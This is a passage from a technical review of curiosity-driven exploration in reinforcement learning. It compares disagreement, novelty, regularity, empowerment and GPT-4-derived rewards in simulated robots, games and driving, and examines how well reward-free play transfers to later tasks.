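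MaxInfoRL combines OpAx's upper bound with a task reward. Its policy maximises the expected task reward plus two bonuses, one for varied actions and one for information. The agent's ensemble predicts both the next state and the task reward, but the agent uses it only to calculate the information bonus, not to plan. Sukhija and colleagues adjust the weight of this bonus automatically during training, so it doesn't need tuning for each task. In their tests on simulated robots, MaxInfoRL outperformed several standard algorithms that explore by adding randomness to their actions.

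They note that information gain depends on all the data collected so far, which violates the Markov assumption that a reward depends only on the current state and action. Like most researchers, they treat it as an ordinary reward anyway because this works well in practice. They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero, but only for a simplified version of the method for *bandit* problems, in which actions have no effect on later states.

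## Free play with objects: how the model's structure decides what the agent explores

The guarantee for OpAx applies to an agent that keeps exploring until nothing it can reach is uncertain. A robot with one day of free play will leave most things unlearned, so what it learns first matters. The simulated arm can move its empty gripper in endless ways, each with a slightly uncertain outcome, while stacking and throwing depend on rare contacts with the blocks.

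Disagreement gives such contacts no special weight. The arm seeks them only if its models disagree about them, which depends partly on how the networks are designed. Sancaktar and colleagues built an agent called CEE-US (Curious Exploration using Epistemic Uncertainty via Structured Models) to control the arm. They designed its networks on the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that act on one another.

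### One node per object

A *graph neural network* represents a scene as nodes joined by edges. In CEE-US each object is a node, and an edge joins every pair. Let $s^i$ be the state of object $i$, and let $c$ hold the gripper's state and the chosen action. A small network $g_{\text{edge}}$ computes a message for each ordered pair of objects. Another, $g_{\text{node}}$, uses the average message to predict how an object will change:

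$$e^{ij} = g_{\text{edge}}(s^i_t, s^j_t, c), \qquad \hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} = s^i_t + g_{\text{node}}\big(s^i_t,\, c,\, \operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i} e^{ij}\big).$$

A third network predicts the gripper's next state from $c$ and the average of all the messages.

The model uses the same $g_{\text{edge}}$ and $g_{\text{node}}$ for every object. When the arm pushes the red block, training adjusts weights that also predict the blue block, so one push improves the model of both. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects, so a model trained with four blocks can run with six.

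The comparison agent uses *multilayer perceptrons*, ordinary networks that read the whole scene as one list of numbers. Each block has its own place in the list and its own weights, so the network has to learn mostly from scratch how each block responds to a push.

Both agents have an ensemble of five networks and use the same cross-entropy planner, with 128 sequences of 30 actions and three rounds of refinement before every movement. Successive actions in a sequence are similar, so the arm makes long sweeps instead of jittering in place. The planner scores each sequence by adding up the networks' disagreement over its 30 steps. Planning each movement takes about 58,000 one-step predictions. After 2,000 movements, the agent trains all five networks on everything it has recorded, which completes one *iteration* of play.

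When a task arrives, the planner maximises the task's reward instead, averaged over the members' predictions.

### Where the models disagree

The effect of the structure is easiest to see in Playground, a walled floor where a ball-shaped agent can push a light cube, a heavy cube, a pyramid and a cylinder. Sancaktar and colleagues calculated the ensemble's disagreement for an agent moving in each of eight directions from every point on a fine grid.

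After one iteration, disagreement was uniform. After 25, the structured ensemble disagreed mainly around the objects. The unstructured ensemble disagreed little there, because its members had been trained on plenty of free movement and very few collisions, and they all predicted that the agent would pass straight through the objects. Their disagreement took more than 100 iterations to become a useful guide to the objects, and it was also high along the walls.

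The unstructured ensemble's members agreed in the places that mattered even though they lacked data there, contrary to the usual reasoning that models disagree where they lack data. The structured ensemble probably avoided this because a few collisions with any object changed its predictions about all of them. But the graph determines which gaps in the data lead to disagreement, and the structured ensemble made the same mistake at the left wall. At iteration 25 it had little data from there, and its members agreed that nothing unusual would happen. The walls are not objects in the graph, so experience with objects did not help.

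### What play looked like

In Construction, the environment with the arm and four blocks, more complex behaviour appeared in stages. Sancaktar and colleagues count 45 iterations as an hour of robot time.

| Behaviour | Iterations | Movements | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly moves one block | About 8 | 16,000 | 11 minutes |
| Lifts blocks | About 30 | 60,000 | 40 minutes |
| Often throws, flips or moves several blocks | About 50 | 100,000 | 67 minutes |

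The unstructured ensemble with the same planner developed similar play, but more slowly. In Playground, it needed about ten times as much data to reach comparable levels of interaction.

Three other agents trained an exploration policy instead of planning. Their rewards were one-step disagreement, random network distillation (RND) and ICM's prediction error. In Playground they spent most of their time in open space or against the walls, although the RND agent eventually touched objects in at least 10% of its steps. In Construction they rarely touched a block even after 300 iterations. Most of that failure seems to come from the lack of planning. When Sancaktar and colleagues used RND's reward in the planner, even with unstructured networks, the arm interacted with blocks far more than it did under the RND policy.

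The full 300 iterations correspond to about six and a half hours of robot time, but they took roughly 72 hours to compute on one consumer graphics card. Without faster computing hardware, a physical arm would have spent most of those three days waiting. All these comparisons rest on only three runs per agent.

### Tasks after play

In Playground, the task was to push all the objects to one spot. The score is the share of objects that arrive.

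| Iterations of free play | Structured ensemble | Unstructured ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 250 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

After 250 iterations, an ordinary network trained on its own play planned as well as the graph network, so the graph was not necessary for this task, although it saved a great deal of data. This result also shows that disagreement and planning can prepare an agent for a task without any built-in notion of an object. The unstructured network can still handle only the four objects it trained on, while the structured one scored 0.93 with both three and five objects of random types.

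No such tie appeared with the arm. These are the results with four blocks after 300 iterations.

| Task | Structured ensemble | Unstructured ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Move each block to its own target | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Flip the blocks | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Throw the blocks onto distant targets | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Build two towers of two | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Build one tower of four | 0.02 | 0 |

For the first three tasks, the score is again the share of blocks. A tower counts only if it is complete, which partly explains the low numbers for building. After another 100 iterations of play, the unstructured ensemble still had not caught up on moving or flipping blocks, but this does not rule out that it would eventually, as it did in Playground.

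Changing the number of blocks did little harm when the task was to move or flip them. With two to six blocks on the table, the structured model moved at least 94% of them to their targets and flipped at least 83%. Stacking success fell from 91% with two blocks to 27% with three. With each extra block, small errors are more likely to topple the tower, and the planning horizon is only 30 steps.

A preliminary test used Robodesk, a simulated desk whose parts move in different ways. After free play there, CEE-US opened the drawer in 97% of attempts, opened the sliding cabinet in 87%, pressed the green button in 87%, and pushed a flat block off the table in 58%.

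#### Where the objects come from

In all these tests, the simulator gives the agent each object's exact position, which a real robot has to work out from camera images. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents ObjectZero, which extracts objects from images with a pretrained network and predicts their movements with a graph network. ObjectZero learns tasks rather than playing freely, so it shows only that object extraction and graph-based prediction can work together.

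The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two drawbacks of object-based models. They rely on the assumption that a scene divides cleanly into separate things, which would fail for sand or cloth. The number of possible interactions also grows with the square of the number of objects, from 12 ordered pairs with four blocks to 380 with twenty.

### Better data, or just a better model?

CEE-US differs from the unstructured agent in both the data it collects and the model it plans with, so the task results alone cannot show which difference mattered. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore discarded the world models and trained new policies on only the stored data. For each agent's data, they used an algorithm that takes the scene as a flat list.

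| Task for the new policy | Data from CEE-US | Data from the unstructured planner | Data from the RND policy | Data from the ICM policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground: go to a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Playground: push one object to a target | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Construction: reach a point | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Construction: move one block to a target | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

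CEE-US collected better data, mainly for tasks that involve objects. The Playground data sets hold 500,000 transitions, or 250 iterations, and at that point the two ensembles planned equally well even though the agents' play had differed greatly. A planner needs only a model of how pushing works, because it can work out the rest of the task itself. A policy trained on stored data probably needs examples closer to the task, such as objects moving to many different places, and the unstructured agent had recorded fewer of those.

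#### The same planner with a different reward

Another test kept the graph networks and the planner but replaced disagreement with RND's novelty reward. The arm touched and flipped blocks less but held them in the air more. This may be because once the graph networks can predict how one block behaves when lifted, they can predict it for every block, so disagreement about lifting fades. RND's separate network doesn't generalize across blocks in this way, so it keeps rewarding the arm for carrying each block to each new position.

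Frequent lifting did not significantly improve stacking or moving blocks to targets. CEE-US did better at flipping and throwing, and it reached its final performance on moving blocks sooner. Sancaktar and colleagues concluded that the model's uncertainty is a better guide for exploration than novelty.

A later experiment supports this only in part. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, repeated the comparison with six blocks during play and five runs per agent. Disagreement did much better at building a tower of three (0.40 against 0.07). The two rewards were statistically indistinguishable on moving blocks (0.90 against 0.91), throwing (0.49 against 0.42) and flipping (0.73 against 0.82), where the earlier advantage had disappeared.

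The same experiment included an agent that planned for disagreement only one step ahead. It moved blocks to their targets almost as well as the others, with a score of 0.89, but never built the tower. Almost any curious planner with a graph network seems able to lift and carry blocks, but stacking them requires particular experiences that are hard to get.

### Uncertain events that are not useful

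The graph draws the arm toward blocks, but it doesn't determine what the arm does with them. Sancaktar and colleagues observed that agents like CEE-US prefer "chaotic" dynamics, such as throwing, flipping and poking, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Five models that almost agree about how a block leaves the gripper may disagree widely about where it lands. A block set down gently on another hardly moves, so the models soon agree and the reward is small. An arm rewarded for disagreement therefore gains little from practising the careful placement that stacking requires.

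This objection is deeper than the noisy-television problem. The uncertainty about a thrown block is epistemic, at least in a deterministic simulator, and the agent learns from each throw, so expected information gain would favour throwing too. But what the agent learns is less useful for the tasks people are likely to set.

#### A preference for order

Their remedy is RaIR, short for Regularity as Intrinsic Reward, which rewards arrangements that repeat themselves. For each pair of blocks, the agent records how far apart they are along the two horizontal directions, rounded to a grid. If $p(x)$ is the share of pairs with offset $x$, the reward is the negative entropy of these shares:

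$$r_{\text{RaIR}} = \sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Three scattered blocks have three different offsets, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. In an evenly spaced row, two of the three offsets are equal, which lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. In a tower, all three offsets are zero, so the entropy is also zero. A tower is therefore the most regular arrangement, but only because the measure ignores height. With height included, a row on the table would score as well as a tower.

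CEE-US then plans for $r_{\text{RaIR}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{dis}}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column below gives the planner's success when it uses the true simulator instead of a learned model.

| Task | Both rewards | Regularity only | Disagreement only | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Two towers of two | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Pyramid of five | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
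| Pyramid of six | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Move six blocks to targets | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Throw four blocks | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Flip four blocks | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The regularity reward alone beat disagreement alone on every building task, even though it does not reward learning. For those tasks, rewarding roughly the right kind of behavior helped more than rewarding uncertainty. But with regularity alone, once the arm had made a spaced row of blocks, it tended to leave the row untouched for the rest of the episode, because any movement would lower the reward. Adding disagreement rewarded further exploration, and the combination performed best on all four building tasks.

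But success at throwing fell by about a third. RaIR shifts the arm's effort from one set of tasks to another, and several of the tests happened to reward order. It also relies on a designer who knows which numbers describe the blocks' positions and which of them to compare. Leaving out height, for instance, builds in the knowledge that people like to stack things. Even with the best learned model, the planner built a pyramid of six in only 18% of attempts, compared with 81% with a perfect model (last column).

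#### Borrowed human interests

The SENSEI agent of Sancaktar and colleagues gets its preference from GPT-4's judgements of which images look interesting. It works from images and has no graph of objects, so its focus on objects has to come from those judgements. On the Robodesk desk, Plan2Explore interacted with the objects less than SENSEI did and mostly stretched its arm. CEE-US had learned to use the desk without GPT-4, but it received the exact position of every part.

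The agent still needs model disagreement. In a dungeon game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a chest, a version that followed only GPT-4's preferences often brought the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there with the key counted as interesting and opening the chest ended the episode. In another game, the same version picked up the key but did not explore enough to find the door. The full agent, which also used disagreement, completed both tasks more often during free play, before anyone had set them.

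Sancaktar and colleagues then gave the learned world models to a new agent that practised these tasks. It learned faster with SENSEI's model than with Plan2Explore's, which was not consistently better than starting from scratch. The comparison favours SENSEI somewhat, because its preferences come from images that Plan2Explore had collected over 500,000 steps, and those steps do not count toward SENSEI's play.

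The judgements were cheap but took a fair amount of preparation. GPT-4 compared 100,000 pairs of images for each game and 200,000 for the desk, at about $0.002 a pair, or $400 for one camera view of the desk. It made mistakes when the arm hid objects, so the researchers used two cameras and kept only the 70% of pairs for which GPT-4 gave the same answer from both views. They had also selected the desk pairs with a hand-written rule for what counts as interesting, to make sure the images differed enough. Their prompt listed the kinds of behaviour to look for, but the list mattered little, since the agent interacted with objects about as often when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk.

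A harder limit is that GPT-4 can only rank what the first round of exploration has found. More rounds may help. In a Pokémon game described in *sensei icml rebuttal*, a reward trained on a second generation of images could distinguish a gym, which matters for winning, from an unimportant museum, but a reward trained on the first generation could not. In *Imagine, verify, execute*, a vision-language model proposes what a robot should try next, and a verification step checks the proposals because they are often physically impossible or uninformative.

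### Curiosity and control

An agent could also prefer situations it can control. *Empowerment* measures this control as the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, maximized over the probabilities of choosing each action. If the agent has three actions and each reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is about 1.58 bits. On slippery ice, where every action leads to the same random mix of states, it is zero.

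*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared empowerment with novelty and information gain in small grid worlds with ice and deadly lava. An agent that kept a table of transitions and was rewarded for predicted information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often slid from the ice into the lava. An agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

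The tabular agent has more to learn on ice because an action with several possible outcomes takes more tries to learn than an action with one, and nothing in its reward discourages dying. This explains its deaths more simply than Mantiuk and colleagues' interpretation, which is that information gain fails to distinguish randomness from the agent's ignorance.

Their other agent learned a world model from images, and its "information gain" was a different quantity, which measured how far each new observation changed the model's estimate of the current state. Even an agent that knew the exact probabilities of a wall's movements would collect this reward at every step, because it could not predict the wall's next position. The agent did become fixated on randomly moving walls, but that is evidence against this retrospective reward and little evidence about disagreement.

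The novelty reward failed because the world model's codes kept shifting in a few dimensions as the model trained. The reward counted how often the agent had met each code, so familiar places kept looking new, and this agent saw the least variety of all the agents. The best type of world model can also depend on the reward. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues found that competency rewards, the family that includes empowerment, worked better with world models that don't reconstruct images, while curiosity worked best with one that does.

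When Mantiuk and colleagues later tested the image-based agent with task rewards, novelty and information gain had prepared it better for predictable worlds, while empowerment had prepared it better for random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either component alone, but their advantage was smaller than in the tabular experiment.

### Play without an uncertainty reward

Two robotics projects from 2026 keep free play but don't use uncertainty to guide it. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains a video world model on a robot's autonomous play. It argues that seeking whatever most reduces the model's uncertainty, though ideal, is impractical on a real robot. The model would need constant updates, and the reward would drift as it learned, making the robot's behaviour unstable and harder to monitor for safety. *PlayWorld* instead draws varied behaviour from a pretrained robot policy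 and reports broad coverage of interactions. The robot stays close to what that policy would do, so it is unlikely to discover anything far outside the policy's training.

*PlayPolicy* (2026) goes further and uses human play. It argues that curiosity rewards do not steer a robot toward the safe contact with objects that skilled handling requires. CEE-US partly addresses this problem, since its graph networks led the arm to the blocks within minutes of robot time. But the arm then began throwing them, and neither the networks nor the reward encouraged careful handling.

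## Does exploration without reward prepare an agent for later tasks?

CEE-US learned to flip and throw blocks in free play but seldom managed to build a tower, so how much its play helped depended on the later task. Larger studies, with as many as 25 tasks and 24 intrinsic rewards, show how widely this holds, but their results are hard to compare because the agents carry over different things from free play.

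### What the agent keeps and what it is told

After exploring, an agent can keep its world model, its stored data, its exploration policy, or any combination of these. The world model applies to any task in the same environment, because the reward doesn't change how a block responds to a push. The agent can use the stored data to improve that model, or to work out what reward each past step would have earned in a later task. The policy contains useful skills, such as keeping a legged robot upright, but it also steers the agent toward novelty, which the task may not reward.

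Researchers also disagree about what "zero-shot" means. In most studies, a zero-shot agent still receives the task's reward function. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used the term more strictly in *InDRiVE*, where they ran a driving agent's exploration policy on new roads without changing the policy or giving the agent a task.

| Zero-shot test | What the agent receives | What it does before the test |
|---|---|---|
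| Little and Sommer's small worlds | The reward at each state | Plans with its table of transitions |
| CEE-US | A reward function | Plans with its ensemble |
| Plan2Explore | A reward function | Labels its stored data with rewards, then trains a reward predictor and a new policy |
| Keller and colleagues | The task's rewards, recorded during free play | Trains a reward predictor and a separate task policy, neither of which affects exploration |
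| Khanzada and Kwon | Nothing | Nothing |

Khanzada and Kwon's test shows whether curious behaviour happens to resemble the task. The other tests show whether exploring without reward taught the agent what it needs for a task, provided someone can write that task as a reward function.

### Plan2Explore on 20 tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker. To compare with Plan2Explore's zero-shot results, they trained Dreamer, the agent it extends, on each task separately with the task's reward from the start.

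Sekar and colleagues concluded that Plan2Explore "almost matches" the agent with rewards. They ran every agent on eight of the tasks, selected with features such as rare rewards and long planning horizons, and fewer agents on the other twelve. The results are less uniform when the scores, again out of 1,000, are averaged separately for the two groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Plan2Explore | Prediction error with planning | Random actions | Dreamer with task rewards |
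|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight main tasks | 637 | 442 | 218 | 702 |
| Other twelve tasks | 515 | 521 | 425 | 690 |
| All 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 91% of Dreamer's score on the main tasks but only 75% on the other tasks, where disagreement had no advantage over prediction error. Random exploration prepared the agent better than Plan2Explore did for four tasks, three of which involve a finger that spins or turns an object. The largest gap was in walking on four legs, where Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer scored 921. Disagreement seems to have helped most where random movement rarely produces useful data. Most of the main tasks are like this, so they are a reasonable test of exploration but a poor sample of tasks in general.

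The few-shot test used the same eight tasks. Plan2Explore explored for 1,000 episodes without reward, then had 150 episodes with the task's reward. Its average score was 644, compared with 538 for prediction error, 155 for random exploration and 700 for Dreamer, which received the reward in all 1,150 episodes. Plan2Explore had scored 637 zero-shot after 3,500 episodes without reward, so the 150 episodes with reward helped at least as much as another 2,500 without it.

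Sekar and colleagues tested whether an agent that learns a single task acquires a world model general enough to make exploration without reward unnecessary. They took the data that Dreamer had collected while learning to run forward as the "cheetah", a simulated two-legged runner, and used it to test zero-shot policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer's data prepared the agent about as badly as random data did, while Plan2Explore performed well on all three movements. As an agent gets better at running forward, it sees less of anything else, so its model has little basis for predicting a backflip. This is the clearest evidence for exploring without reward when the later tasks are unknown, although it comes from one body and three movements that the researchers added for this test.

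### Carrying over the policy

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight intrinsic rewards under equal conditions. Its twelve tasks use a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent explored for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then trained for 100,000 steps with one. In the second phase, the agents continued training the policy and value network from the first but discarded the stored data. None of them planned with a world model.

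The benchmark counts a task as solved when an agent matches the score of one trained on that task for 2 million steps. No intrinsic reward led agents to solve most tasks, and agents using the best ones reached 40–70% of the required score. Exploring for longer did not reliably help, since later performance stayed level or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons. When agents received exact positions and speeds, a network with no pretraining learned the tasks about as well as most of the pretrained ones.

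Disagreement was not clearly the best reward overall. Laskin and colleagues named two entropy rewards, APT and Proto-RL, as the best for agents that received positions and speeds, and ICM's prediction error as the best for agents that saw images. On the four-legged robot with exact positions and speeds, however, disagreement averaged 673 over the four tasks and random network distillation (RND) 671, compared with 464 for APT, 203 for ICM and 254 for an agent without free play. With camera images, disagreement averaged only 197 on the same tasks, slightly below the 224 of the agent without free play.

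### Adding a world model

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) repeated the image-based benchmark with agents that learn a world model and got different results. The scores below are percentages of the score a reference agent reached on each task after 2 million steps. Agents with a world model were compared to a reference agent that had one, and the other agents to a reference agent without one, but the two reference agents scored similarly.

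| Agent, after 100,000 steps on the task | Score |
|---|---|
| No free play, no world model | 18% |
| No free play, with a world model | 28% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | 77% |
| Plan2Explore with a better method of adaptation | 89% |
| Latent Bayesian surprise with the same method | 94% |

Disagreement did about twice as well with a world model as without one, as did many other rewards. On the arm tasks, even random actions were among the more effective ways to collect data. Latent Bayesian surprise, which measures how much each new observation changes the model's estimate of the current state, performed best. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent became fixated on randomly moving walls with a reward of this type, but the benchmark has no such distraction.

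Rajeswar and colleagues also tested which parts of the agent to keep. Keeping the world model gave the largest improvement. Keeping the value network consistently made results worse, because it had learned to predict intrinsic rewards. Keeping the policy helped the legged robots, especially the four-legged one, but harmed the arm. The arm's exploration policy tended to swing it far from its starting position, while the targets were usually closer. The smaller the rewarded area, the more keeping the policy hurt the arm's results. URLB's rule of always keeping both the policy and the value network therefore put every intrinsic reward at a disadvantage.

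Zero-shot results were weaker. Plan2Explore's model learned to predict the task reward during free play and was then used for planning without practice on the task. This worked better than 100,000 steps of learning from scratch, but practice still improved results considerably. Zero-shot planning tended to fall further behind when practice changed the model's predictions along good trajectories more (a correlation of −0.62). Free play had apparently left gaps in the parts of the model needed for the tasks. The planner also contributed to the shortfall, since it generally did worse than a trained policy even after practice.

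URLB tests an agent on the same robot it explored with, which makes a world model unusually easy to reuse. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore let agents explore without reward, then changed the lengths of the robots' legs and added delays and noise. The pretrained agents still learned faster than new ones. When the changes to the four-legged robot were small or moderate, pretrained agents did better after 100,000 steps of practice than new agents did after a million.

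### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues compared three times as many rewards as Laskin and colleagues had. They tested nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competency rewards in DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer. Each reward could influence the world model only through the data the agent collected. They also trained the world model in three different ways: to reconstruct the current observation, to predict the code of the next observation, or to match its internal state to the code of the current observation.

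#### Zero-shot results

The first test covered 25 tasks from the Control Suite. Agents explored for 1 million steps without a reward, using readings from the robot's own body instead of images. Many matched the score of an agent that had trained on the task. Disagreement, conditional information gain (CIG) and the Never Give Up (NGU) reward all scored near the top.

In Craftax, even after 5 million steps, the best agent reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Plain prediction error did especially well, while many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random actions on the control tasks did not do so in Craftax. Keller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the structure of the game. The player has to gather materials and make simple tools before it can craft a stone pickaxe, so the model must represent long chains of dependent steps. Craftax also has much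 less of the regular physics that a model can exploit in a robot's movements.

A broader version of the cheetah test covered all 24 rewards. Agents controlling a two-legged walker explored the environment for the standing task, then had to stand, walk and run zero-shot. The comparison agent had collected its data while learning to stand. Curiosity rewards produced the largest gains over this agent in walking and running. With body readings as input, some explorers matched or nearly matched agents trained on the task itself.

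A test in a simulated kitchen was less encouraging. With RND, the arm succeeded at the microwave task every time, but none of the rewards tested led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL ever succeeded with one of the burners, in 20% of attempts. Keller and colleagues treat this ranking as descriptive only, because they ran different groups of methods with different versions of the code.

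#### Few-shot results

In the few-shot tests, the agent again kept its world model and stored data but not its policy. A new task policy first trained for 5,000 updates inside the frozen world model. The agent then acted in the environment for 200,000 steps as the walker or 500,000 in Craftax, while both the policy and the world model trained.

The best result in Craftax came from NGU, which multiplies a state's novelty relative to others in the same sequence by RND's measure of its novelty over the agent's lifetime. After about 0.5 million steps of practice on the task, the NGU agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent without free play, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Keller and colleagues describe this as a sixfold saving in practice, but that figure leaves out the 5 million steps of free play. Including them, the NGU agent took 5.5 million steps, more than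 the agent that learned the task from scratch. If free play saved 2.6 million steps on every task, the total saving would exceed the 5 million steps of free play after two tasks.

Averaged over nine settings, the gains from free play were as follows.

| Reward | Family | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | 25.8% |
| NGU | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
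| MAX's divergence | Curiosity | 18.0% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| CIG | Curiosity | 10.7% |
| A variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

The gain compares two agents that have both practised the task for $B$ steps, one after free play and one from scratch:

$$\text{gain} = 100\,\frac{J_{\text{free play}}(B) - J_{\text{scratch}}(B)}{J_{\text{task}}}.$$

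Here $J$ is an agent's average score, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is a reference score from an agent trained on the task. In the running task, where the reference score is about 553, a gain of 19.8% would be about 109 points. The increase from 5.9 to 15.8 in Craftax is also reported as 168%, but that percentage is relative to the from-scratch score of 5.9, so it isn't directly comparable to gains measured relative to $J_{\text{task}}$.

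The agent that learns from scratch has had no free play, so the gain includes whatever an agent would get from extra data of any kind. It does not measure how much better disagreement is than random actions. The nine settings cover only two environments, since they combine three types of world model with the walker's running task using body readings, the same task using images, and Craftax. With so few environments, the differences between the average scores of RND, disagreement and MAX are too small to rank them.

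#### Was curiosity the best family?

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity combined with a model that reconstructs observations is the strongest approach overall. To compare families of rewards, they ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores of the best four in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

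This comparison favours curiosity over entropy because it includes only the best four of nine curiosity rewards but all four entropy rewards, even the weak variant of APT. The researchers also chose those four curiosity rewards using the results they then reported. Curiosity also led in the separate zero-shot tests, so its lead is probably real. But an entropy reward has the highest mean gain in the table, and gains vary widely within each family, so knowing that a reward belongs to the curiosity family is not enough to predict how well it will work.

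A better zero-shot score did not always mean faster adaptation. When Keller and colleagues trained the task policy for longer inside the frozen world model, the walker improved on both measures. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but reduced the benefit of later practice, and 500,000 updates reduced that benefit further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy had become committed to what the world model had already learned, which made it slower to learn the rest of the game.

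### Why CIG won one comparison and lost another

Joseph and colleagues found that CIG clearly outperformed plain disagreement across twelve tasks, while Keller and colleagues found that CIG gave only about half the gain. Joseph and colleagues measured coverage and chance successes during free play and never gave the agent a task afterwards, whereas Keller and colleagues measured only how well the agent did on later tasks.

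Better exploration does not necessarily produce a better model for a given task. CIG discounts actions that would test the same thing twice, which suits environments with many separate things to discover, such as a maze or a table of cubes. A walker that has to run needs accurate predictions about one repeated movement, so it may lack data from repeated attempts at that movement. Neither study tested this explanation.

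Joseph and colleagues used the same ensemble for both rewards, whereas Keller and colleagues gave resampled data to the members of the disagreement ensemble but not the CIG ensemble. Keller and colleagues' results therefore mix the effect of the reward formula with the effect of the ensemble. Their environments also had none of the distractions that Joseph and colleagues deliberately added to some tasks.

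Both results can therefore be correct. CIG finds more during free play in environments with many separate things to discover, but so far there is no evidence that it prepares an agent better for later tasks than plain disagreement.

### Driving in a new town

Khanzada and Kwon's driving agent, InDRiVE, explored one simulated town for 500,000 steps with disagreement as its only reward. It saw a forward view in which colours marked the road, vehicles and other categories. Khanzada and Kwon then tested it on fixed routes in that town and in a second town it had never visited. A drive counted as successful if the car reached the end without colliding, leaving the road, crossing a lane marking or going the wrong way.

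For the few-shot tests, they froze the world model, initialized a task policy from the exploration policy, and trained it for 10,000 steps in the first town. Dreamer trained on each task's reward for 510,000 steps.

| Successful drives | Disagreement | RND | ICM | Dreamer with task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, first town | 75.7% | 68.6% | 62.6% | Not tested |
| Zero-shot, new town | 73.2% | 55.8% | 48.6% | Not tested |
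| Lane following after practice, new town | 93.7% | 95.0% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Collision avoidance after practice, new town | 94.8% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 88.4% |

Curiosity alone teaches a car to stay in its lane, probably because a collision, a lane violation or driving off the road ended the episode during free play. Disagreement is never negative, so an agent that crashed lost all the reward it could still have collected. This discouraged bad driving without an explicit penalty.

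This may also explain part of disagreement's lead. In Khanzada and Kwon's formulas, ICM and RND subtract a running average from their rewards, but disagreement does not. An agent whose rewards average about zero loses little on average when an episode ends early. The zero-shot comparison would then partly measure how strongly each reward discouraged crashing rather than how well it guided exploration.

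The agent also received no information about the route, so the test does not show that it can navigate. Khanzada and Kwon describe the result as evidence of basic driving and intersection handling. After practice, the agent trained with disagreement was still clearly better at avoiding collisions, but the one trained with RND was slightly better at following lanes. The car had only nine combinations of steering and throttle and no brake, and the evidence for transfer comes from a single new town.

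There is much less evidence from real robots. The real arm in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* learned to touch new objects, and SoftAE ran on a real soft arm, but neither experiment compared intrinsic rewards on a range of later tasks. Keller and colleagues and Khanzada and Kwon both leave transfer to real robots for future work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, cites DreamZero, a model of video and robot actions that made some progress on tasks absent from its robot training data. This suggests that predictive models can transfer, but it does not test whether disagreement is a good way to collect data for them.

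### Other explanations for the gains

Most of these experiments use small environments that stay the same between free play and the task. A walker on flat ground has few places to discover, and its standing, walking and running tasks all depend on the same body, so almost any sustained activity provides some relevant data. In Craftax and the kitchen, a task can depend on one particular object or a sequence of steps, and the results there are much less complete.

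Separating exploration from later tasks is also artificial. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that most of the evidence comes from measuring exploration directly or from giving the agent tasks only after a separate exploration stage. A household robot would have to explore while it worked, and its later experience could overwrite what it had learned from exploring.

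These studies ran each agent enough times to establish the large gap between Plan2Explore and random actions on the cheetah's running task, but not the small differences among the leading rewards. Laskin and colleagues ran each agent ten times, Joseph and colleagues ran theirs five times, as did Khanzada and Kwon, and Sekar and colleagues ran theirs three times.

Disagreement may help only because it makes the agent visit more states. If so, any reward that spread the agent's visits equally well would help as much, whether or not it was connected to information gain. Many rewards give similar results in the same world-model agent, and random actions succeed on tasks where random movement already covers the relevant states. Both findings are consistent with this explanation. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) makes coverage the objective.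 In a simple room, its agent often visited the later goal during exploration and transferred to the later task. Agents trained with RND, APT and several other rewards failed to transfer, but the comparison did not include disagreement.

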